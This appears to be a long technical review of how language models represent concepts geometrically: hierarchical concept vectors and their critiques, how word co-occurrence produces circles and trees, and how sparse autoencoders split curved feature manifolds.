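The difference between the vectors for mammal and bird is well defined because each vector has a length. If concepts such as "animal" were only directions, the difference between two of them would depend on how far one went along each. In a trained model, the readings are expected to cluster around the two values without matching them exactly.

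### From organism to dog

The animal vector must not change the odds between mammals and other animals. Under the causal inner product, it must therefore be perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}$, the step that narrows "animal" to "mammal". Park and colleagues prove that this holds at every level of a hierarchy if the vectors exist. The vector for dog is then a sum of four perpendicular parts:

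$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{dog}} = \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{organism}} + (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{organism}}) + (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) + (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{dog}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}}).$$

If each part had a length of one, the chain would look like this:

| Concept | Coordinates | Length | Cosine similarity with dog |
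|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Animal | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Mammal | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

More specific concepts have longer vectors, and each vector includes the vectors of all the broader concepts it belongs to. The vectors for mammal and bird share their first two parts, so they should be similar. If their last parts were perpendicular to each other, their cosine similarity would be 0.67.

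The vectors for the members of a category form the corners of a solid, or of a triangle when there are three members. If mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, shifting the model's representation toward mammal, at right angles to the side between bird and fish, makes mammals more likely without changing the ratio of birds to fish. If the three vectors lay on a line with bird in the middle, any shift along the line that made mammals more likely would also change that ratio.

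The same argument applies to larger categories. If a model can give $k$ categories any combination of probabilities, their vectors must be the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and in general a solid with $k$ corners in $k-1$ dimensions. A simplex is one kind of polytope, the general term for a solid with flat sides. The seven days of the week, if arranged in a plane, form a heptagon, which is a polytope but not a simplex. Any push towards Monday in the heptagon also raises Tuesday and Sunday relative to Thursday, whereas in a simplex the model can raise one category without favouring any of the others.

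### Tests on 957 categories

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. They kept every set that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, counting words in all the sets below it. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

The researchers estimated each category's vector by using a variant of linear discriminant analysis to look for a direction that separates the category's words from the rest of the vocabulary and along which those words have nearly equal values. They fitted the vector to 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors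 among the words, making each category a meaningless group, the values for held-out members fell to about 0.

The right angles also appeared. For most noun categories, the cosine similarity between a parent's vector and the step from parent to child was close to zero with whitening, but not without it. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

A steering test gave the expected averages. Adding a vector of length one that pointed from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change varied widely across pairs of words, however, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal typically changed by a factor of about three, in one direction or the other. The test also adds little to the evidence from angles,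 because the vector is added after the last layer and the change in log-odds therefore depends only on dot products between the added vector and the output vectors, whatever the text.

### The same shapes from nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025 blog track) that these shapes would appear even if the model had learned nothing about categories. They ran Park and colleagues' original code on two new lists, one of emotion words sorted into types such as joy and sadness, and one of five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated things.

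The nonsense categories formed simplices and showed right angles, much as the animal categories had. The plot for joy and sadness also showed a right angle, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Random output vectors from an untrained matrix produced the same shapes for animal words.

Golechha and colleagues explain this by looking at what whitening does to arbitrary vectors. The simpler case is a model with at least as many dimensions as words. Take six words in six dimensions. Leaving aside the subtraction of the average, whitening makes their vectors exactly perpendicular, wherever they started. Call the whitened vectors $\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{f}$, each of length one, and invent a category that contains the first three words and a subcategory that contains only the first. The vector for the category, with the length that the theory requires, is $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})/3$,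 and the vector for the subcategory is $\mathbf{a}$. The step between them is perpendicular to the category:

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}\cdot\left(\mathbf{a}-\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}\right) = \frac{2-1-1}{9} = 0.$$

Any other invented hierarchy would pass in the same way. The category's three words also form an equilateral triangle, which is a simplex.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions (about 125 times as many in Gemma), so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in a space with many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in $n$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma this is 0.022, which puts a typical pair within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. An invented hierarchy would therefore still approximately pass the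 test, and a real one would have to do clearly better to count as evidence.

Simplices are even easier to get by chance. Three random points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points will almost certainly form a simplex. So if a picture shows four kinds of animal at the corners of a tetrahedron, one would expect the same of any four groups of words.

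### Which controls answer the objection

In a public reply, Park agreed that the first version of the work lacked sufficient baselines. The second version added several, some of which address the objection better than others.

One control replaced each category's parent with a random category. The right angle disappeared, and Park concluded that high dimensions alone do not produce it. This control is weak because the parent's vector appears on both sides of the comparison. If the random parent $\mathbf{p}$ and the child $\mathbf{c}$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ is −0.71. Nearly perpendicular random vectors would therefore give a large negative value.

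Another control shuffled the output vectors among the words but kept the rule that every word in the child category also belongs to the parent. The right angle remained, which supports the critics. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, with essentially the same calculation as the one with six words. If a parent's vector is roughly the average over its words, and a child's is the average over some of the same words, the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to the parent's vector, whatever the words are.

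The most informative control combined shuffling with sampling. The researchers estimated each category's vector from a separately chosen 70% of its words, so that a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosine similarity was then about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to zero for the real ones.

A rough calculation shows where −0.2 comes from. Suppose the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the parent has $r$ times as many words as the child. With separate 70% samples, the expected cosine similarity between the averages is about

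$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{r-0.4}},$$

or −0.24 if the parent is twice as large and −0.14 if it is five times as large. Meaningless words have nothing in common beyond the ones that happen to be in both samples, so the right angle fails as soon as the samples differ. Real animal words share a component that any large sample will reveal. For averages, the right angle means that mammal words have the same reading along the animal vector as animal words in general. That is a fact about Gemma's vocabulary, and whitening doesn't guarantee it.

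This control answers the objection about right angles for WordNet categories. The objection about simplices mostly stands. Park replied that the theory predicts more than a simplex, since the words of each category should gather at its corner, but acknowledged that in practice they are somewhat dispersed. The held-out words support a version of this prediction for one category at a time, and the shuffled words don't fit it. The plots of animals at the corners of a simplex don't test the prediction, because the researchers fitted the vectors to the same words they plotted.

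The dispute about emotions is partly about the critics' plot, which Park pointed out was drawn without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' own word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine similarity of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. This is consistent with the theory, since both are emotions and should share that part of their vectors. But it still complicates steering, as Golechha and colleagues argue, because pushing a model away from sadness would then not push it towards joy.

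### Hierarchies inside the model

Whitening the output vectors applies only to the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers open. Their method also needs concepts that a single token can express, which excludes most names. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) avoid both limits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* by studying how a model gets from a child concept to its parent, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan" or from "Babe Ruth" to "baseball player".

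For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the child's activation at one layer, $\mathbf{o}$ is the parent's at another, and $\mathbf{W}$ is an average of the derivatives of the model's own computation. They then ran the map backwards from each parent to get a vector that its children should resemble. To test the maps on unfamiliar parents, they divided each hierarchy near the top. For places, they fitted the maps to Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

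One test checked whether a child's activation was most similar to the correct parent's vector. The other changed the activation, for instance by subtracting the vector for France from the activation for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany, and checked whether the model then preferred "Germany" to "France" as the continuation of "Paris is part of". The comparison method used the average activation of each parent's children. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

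| Domain | Correct parent: maps | Correct parent: averages | Answer changed: maps | Answer changed: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

The maps capture something that the model uses, but many interventions failed. For example, Llama still called LeBron James a basketball player after an intervention meant to make him a tennis player. In Qwen3 14B, the maps identified parents well, but interventions with them changed the answer in only 12% to 55% of cases, depending on the domain.

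Sakata and colleagues also applied maps from one domain to another. These often still identified the right parent, but changed the model's answers much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The directions that affect the model's answers therefore differ between places, people and organisms.

The vectors may still be arranged similarly. The team compared the clouds of parent vectors using persistent homology, which measures holes in a set of points. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text such as film reviews. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the team passed the hierarchical concepts through their maps but took the other nouns' activations directly from the model. It is also unclear how much a shared arrangement depends on perpendicular steps. *Hierarchical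 Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical geometry from how often words appear near one another, without requiring exactly perpendicular directions.

Languages and their families form a small hierarchy with well-known members. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to four Germanic and four Romance languages in three open models. The representations of English, German, Dutch and Swedish formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the vector for the Germanic family, and those of the Romance languages had a similar structure.

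Four random groups of words would also form a tetrahedron, and Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can make most pairs of concepts look nearly perpendicular, so they focus on the exceptions. Related languages lie closer together, which would not be expected of random groups. This is better evidence than the tetrahedron, but it also means that a list of the corners is an incomplete description, because the distances between them carry information too.

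### One layout for many models

A description of categories would be more useful if it applied to more than one model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of words, then compared these patterns of similarity between models. They scored each comparison from 0, for no relation, to 1, for patterns that are the same apart from rotation and size. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through most of their layers.

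However, a word's position changes with the sentence around it. Hu and colleagues placed about a thousand words in sentences that drew attention to different aspects, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of [word]". Each sentence moved different words in different directions, so a single vector could not describe its effect. The direction of greatest variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the movements. Concrete words tended to move in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

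These movements are partly shared across models. The team predicted how a word would move in one model by averaging the movements of other words in that model, weighted by how similarly the words had moved in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were better than chance for Llama, Ministral and Gemma. This suggests that researchers could reuse parts of one model's concept map for another. The result doesn't show that the shared layout consists of simplices or perpendicular steps, since many other arrangements would produce the same similarities.

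### What a tree saves

Haiku represents 150 character counts on a curve that fits in about six dimensions, while a simplex with 150 corners needs 149, only one fewer than giving each corner its own dimension. Unlike the curve, the simplex also gives little help in predicting a new member. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird and fish can be used to predict only the part of the reptile vector that it should share with them.

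Arranging the categories in a tree doesn't reduce the number of dimensions either. Suppose organism divides into animal and plant, animal into mammal, bird, fish and reptile, and mammal into dog, tiger and elephant. The three divisions need one, three and two dimensions, or six in all. The tree ends in seven categories (plant, bird, fish, reptile, dog, tiger and elephant), and a single simplex with seven corners would also need six. The two totals match for any tree in which every division forms a simplex.

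A general rule for getting from child to parent could replace a list of parents, but in the cases studied the linear maps take more space than the list. They worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions. Each dimension requires storing two vectors, so a map takes 300 to 500 vectors, while the largest set of parents in the data, the countries and territories, has only 263 members. However, the maps also work for parents that the researchers did not use to fit them.

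A hierarchy can shorten the description only if the upper levels of the tree are reused. Park and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders look for separate features such as animal, mammal and bird, whose directions overlap heavily because each contains the ones above it. They suggest a dictionary with one entry for animal, one for what distinguishes mammals from other animals, and so on. This dictionary would have just as many entries, and a dog would activate four of them. But a rule that holds for all animals could refer to the animal entry alone, whereas with a list of species it would need a separate connection for each.

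How much a hierarchy shortens a description depends on how often models infer a concept's properties from its category. The experiments with linear maps changed a concept's parent and then asked the model to name the parent, so they did not test whether the model's other answers about the concept would change too. One could test this by changing an unfamiliar species' parent from bird to mammal and asking the model whether the species lays eggs or has fur. If the answers changed together, the model would be reusing the category, and one entry in the description could replace many separate facts about the species.

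## How word statistics produce circles and trees

In text, the word "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August". According to one account of feature manifolds, such regularities are enough to make a language model represent the months as a circle. Karkada and colleagues developed this account for months, years and places. Nava and Wyart extended it to hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

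### Counting which words occur together

Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ in a large body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. For two unrelated words, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records departures from this:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

A matrix entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they occur together twice that often, and −2 if they never do. Karkada and colleagues calculated the matrix for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

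The theory applies most directly to word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector. Training aligns the vectors of words that occur together and pushes other vectors apart. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the result is close to the solution of

$$\min_{\mathbf{W}}\ \lVert \mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^{\top}-\mathbf{M}\rVert^2,$$

where each row of $\mathbf{W}$ is a word's vector. In other words, the dot product of two word vectors should match the matrix entry for that pair.

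Word vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so the match can only be approximate. The best approximation uses the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{M}$ with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ assigns a number $\phi(i)$ to every word $i$. The sum of all the words' numbers, each weighted by how strongly its word co-occurs with word $i$, equals $\lambda\,\phi(i)$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are large when many words have numbers far from zero and words that occur together have similar numbers. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\phi(i)$ for word $i$.

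### Twelve months

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the number of months $d$ between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. We write this entry as $C(d)$. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant.

As with the character counts, the eigenvectors are waves. To see why, number the months from $m = 0$ and give month $m$ the value $\cos(\theta m)$, where $\theta$ is 30 degrees times a whole number $k$. The months $d$ places before and after month $m$ have the same weight, and their values add up to

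$$\cos\theta(m+d)+\cos\theta(m-d) = 2\cos(\theta d)\,\cos(\theta m).$$

Every such pair is therefore a multiple of month $m$'s own value, and so is the whole weighted sum. The multiple is the eigenvalue,

$$\lambda_k = C(0)+2\sum_{d=1}^{5}C(d)\cos(30^\circ kd)+C(6)\cos(180^\circ k).$$

The same steps work for sines, so each $k$ from 1 to 5 gives a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues. The constant wave, $k=0$, has the same value for every month, so subtracting the average removes it.

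To get some numbers, suppose that $C(0)=1$ and that the entry halves with each extra month.

| Cycles per year ($k$) | Dimensions | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 8% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 4% |

The leading pair places month $m$ at 0.575 times $(\cos 30^\circ m,\ \sin 30^\circ m)$, so the months lie in order on a circle. The next pair goes around twice a year. Adding one of its two coordinates as a third dimension makes the circle rise and fall twice, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. This explains why the apparent circles in Mistral 7B also curve through a third dimension.

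Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the prediction on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. A symmetric table for 12 months has 78 separate entries. Replacing them with seven averages, one for each interval from 0 to 6 months, preserved most of the pattern ($R^2$ = 0.87). Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first pair of dimensions and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. Across these four dimensions, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names.

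Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in word vectors from the larger Wikipedia sample and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, although the comparison with Gemma relies mainly on plots. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because about half the eigenvalues of the real matrix are negative, while the simple version of the theory assumes none are.

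"May" was out of place in the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they fitted the axes. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed out of place through all the layers, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt was "The month of the year is May".

### Years, places and missing counts

Historical years don't wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete whole cycles, and the theory predicts an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found such a curve for the years from 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't co-occur with others in the usual way. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depended only on distance produced broad, slowly varying patterns across the map, and the vectors showed similar patterns.

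A linear probe can read a year or a latitude from a curved shape because a sum of these waves can approximate a straight ramp. Each additional wave improves the approximation.

One experiment shows that the circle of months doesn't depend on texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set all the month-to-month entries in the matrix to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The vectors had 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. With as many dimensions as words, they would have reproduced the zeros.

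The missing information came from seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Thousands of such co-occurrence entries affect the leading eigenvectors far more than the 144 entries for pairs of months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore represents how the time of year affects much of the vocabulary, including the month names.

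### A tree of organisms

For hierarchies, Nava and Wyart replaced the interval between months with distance in the WordNet hierarchy. The distance from "bird" to "animal" is one step, and from "bird" to "fish" it is two, because the path goes up to "animal" and down again. On average, co-occurrence fell with distance roughly as

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d},$$

which gives 1.97, 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for distances of 0 to 4.

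Their main example starts with "organism", which divides into "plant" and "animal". "Plant" divides into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Applying the fitted formula to these seven words gives the following eigenvectors.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words positive | 3.47 |
| Plant, flower and tree positive; animal, bird and fish negative | 2.71 |
| Flower positive, tree negative | 1.80 |
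| Bird positive, fish negative | 1.80 |
| Three contrasts between levels of the tree | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

One narrow split gives "flower" the value 1, "tree" −1 and every other word 0. The weighted sum for "flower" is $f(0)-f(2)$, or 1.80. The sum for "plant", "bird" or any other word is zero, because each is equally far from "flower" and "tree". The broad split has a larger eigenvalue because six words have nonzero values and each has close relatives with the same sign. Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular tree where co-occurrence falls with distance, the main eigenvector for a broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a narrower one. A word vector with few dimensions would therefore separate plants from animals before it separated birds from fish.

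To test this on other hierarchies, the researchers sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting words. They compared the first $k$ eigenvectors predicted by the formula with the first $k$ measured in two sets of 2,048-dimensional vectors, one from word2vec's matrix and the other from Gemma 2B's output vectors. They scored how much the subspaces spanned by the two groups overlap, where 1 means the subspaces are the same and unrelated subspaces would average $k/15$. Both sets of vectors scored well above a baseline with shuffled words, and they also beat a stricter baseline that kept each tree's 15 words but shuffled their positions. A different formula for the decay, $1.967\,(1+d)^{-2.153}$, worked as well.

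In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the fit was better than the baselines but much weaker than for the output vectors. These tests used single words as prompts and did not look for the best layer, so they may understate how much of the tree the models represent internally.

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the formula alone and measured the angle between a category and the step to its subcategory. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as in Gemma. Park and colleagues had derived these right angles from the idea that a concept vector should change one concept without disturbing others. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their result shows that word statistics are enough to produce near-right angles, but it doesn't rule out that usefulness also plays a part in training.

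### Why a language model would inherit these statistics

A language model learns to predict the next token rather than to match a table of word pairs, but *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that concepts emerge from this training too, as principal components of the statistics of the training text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average attention between tokens in real models correlates strongly with how often the tokens occur together, which would help explain why co-occurrence counts affect the geometry so much.

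Lack of space is another possible reason. The usual picture of superposition treats overlaps between features as noise to keep small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) noted that correlated features sometimes merge instead, and that there was no comprehensive theory for such cases. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied them by training a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise, the network rebuilds word $i$ as

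$$\hat f_i = \max\Big(0,\ \lVert\mathbf{w}_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big).$$

The sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, it helps for their vectors to overlap, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". In a passage that lists all twelve months, the contributions from opposite sides of the year nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly predict "Christmas". With 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the months formed a circle, and the seasonal words lay near the months they occur with.

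The words "Beatles", "Lennon" and the other band members' surnames are less common and depend even more on their neighbours. The network could barely reconstruct them when they appeared alone, but it reached an $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages because the other words provided the missing information.

Whether the circle appears depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. In the network trained on Wikipedia, the months also became nearly perpendicular as the number of dimensions grew, but Roman numerals still lay in order. A penalty on large weights, common in training language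 models, favoured arrangements that reflected the correlations. On this account, the circle forms because the network compresses the features into few dimensions, and a model with enough dimensions would not form one from the same text.

### Distance along a shape

If co-occurrence determines how similar two vectors are, similarity should also reveal how far apart two values are. Modell and colleagues prove when this is true. For two vectors of length one,

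$$\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}).$$

Suppose that for nearby values a distance $d$ apart, the cosine similarity is a smooth, decreasing function $g(d^2)$, with $g(0)=1$. For small steps, the squared distance between the vectors is then about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$, so the distance is about $d$ times the constant $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that length along the shape is proportional to distance in the concept. The straight-line distance between vectors for values far apart need not be proportional to their distance in the concept, because the shape curves.

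The team tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with later years farther apart. Distance along the curve correlated at 0.99 with differences in $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. For calendar dates in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, the correlation with the number of days between dates was 0.97. The evidence for colours arranged by hue was weaker.

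The researchers chose each scale by hand, and for dates and colours they had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components before the distances matched. They doubt that noise alone explains the discarded components, which often have clear structure.

Under the simple rule that similarity depends only on the interval between two years, every decade would have the same length on the curve. Karkada and colleagues found that this rule roughly holds for Wikipedia, but in GPT-2, which was trained on different text, recent years are evidently farther apart than earlier ones. A description of GPT-2's curve therefore has to include the logarithmic scale as well as the order of the years.

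### One rule for many shapes

The theory could considerably shorten the description of a model, because the same procedure generates the circle of months, the curve of years, the map of states and the tree of organisms. Each shape requires only a definition of distance and a few numbers describing how fast co-occurrence falls with distance. Researchers could also predict a shape from text before examining a model, which they can't do with a list of dictionary features.

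Storan and colleagues extended the rule to other kinds of symmetry. The 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales have 300 co-occurrence entries. Treating pairs of chords as equivalent when transposing or inverting one pair gives the other reduces these to 19 numbers, with an $R^2$ of 0.82. The resulting prediction matched the positions of the chord vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the night sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation of a sphere, and the predicted waves appeared in the activations of five of seven language models. Word vectors trained on four astronomy books matched the prediction less closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

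A less favourable reading is that the shapes merely mirror the text. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated well-known experiments that read places and dates from Llama 2's activations, but used fixed word vectors instead. A linear probe on the average vector of the words in a name predicted the coordinates of places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, and the year of a historical figure's death with 0.42 to 0.57. Llama 2 did better, reaching 0.88 to 0.91 for places, but much of its advantage came from identifying which person or place a name refers to. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which involve no processing of context, predicted years of death as well as Llama-2-7B did.

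These fixed vectors contain rough maps and timelines even though they don't compute anything. Finding a map in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it to reason. For example, word statistics explain why the months form a circle, but Llama adds months as ordinary numbers.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different parts of a description. The rule shortens the description of where a model places its concepts, but it covers little of what later layers do with those positions.

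### Shapes that word counts don't explain

The theory relies on counting words. No word means "42 characters into the line", so the character count has no row in the matrix, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still represents it on a rippled curve. The similarity between neighbouring counts must have another source, perhaps that the model should usually make the same prediction at 42 characters as at 43.

Prieto and colleagues give two examples in which the shape comes from the task rather than from the statistics of the text. One is modular addition, for which small networks learn circles even though no two numbers appear together more often than chance. For the other, they trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and no repeated pairs. The network learned a map, from which a linear probe could predict the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted to,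 with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network was right 98% of the time, compared with 93% when only the map's coordinates were kept and 22% when they were removed, so it relies on the map to answer.

Shapes that depend on the prompt are harder to explain. If a prompt is a random walk over a grid of unrelated words, language models come to arrange those words as a grid, although nothing in their training text placed them that way. Karkada and colleagues suspect that the model counts co-occurrences within the prompt. If so, the rule would describe what the model computes from the prompt as well as what it learned in training.

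## How sparse autoencoders break up curved shapes, and how the shapes can be found

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary holds only directions, so no single entry can represent a circle or a curve. The autoencoder can still rebuild a curved shape by combining several entries, and how many it uses depends on what lowers its training loss. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested the simplest case, points on a circle. As they added entries, each became active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of entries.

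### Why narrower entries lower the loss

An idealised calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the entries point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest entries. If neighbouring entries are an angle $\delta$ apart, in radians, the two strengths add up on average to

$$\frac{\tan(\delta/2)}{\delta/2}.$$

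The total strength is 1.27 with 4 entries, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24, and it can't go below 1. All three autoencoders rebuild the circle perfectly, but training also penalises total strength, so the one with 24 entries has the lowest loss. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it uses 24 entries to describe one circle.

An entry spent on the circle is not available for a rarer feature elsewhere. To study this competition, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that each entry serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

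$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of activations that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of entries that serve it, $L_i$ is the loss on that feature, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary.

An ordinary feature needs one dictionary entry and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, a dictionary of $N$ entries would find the $N$ most common ones. On a shape, the loss may instead fall gradually, as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of entries used for that shape. When $\beta$ is small, each extra entry reduces the loss only a little, but adding entries keeps helping for a long time. The model also assumes that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so features quickly become rare when $\alpha$ is large.

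Suppose every feature is a shape with the same $\beta$. The loss is lowest when the last entry given to each feature brings the same benefit. That benefit is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, which leads to

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 100 times as large yields only about 29 times as many features. The loss falls as a power of $N$ in both cases, so a smooth curve of loss against dictionary size doesn't show that the new entries represent new features.

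A single shape can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a shape with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$ and all the other features were ordinary. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million entries went to that one shape.

### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Nobody knows either exponent for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. They suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.07 to 0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size, but call this highly speculative.

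They also measured how often dictionary entries fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Firing frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless regime.

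Shapes that vary in radius give better evidence against runaway tiling. When the artificial points lay between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. These four entries point in both directions along two axes, since strengths can't be negative.

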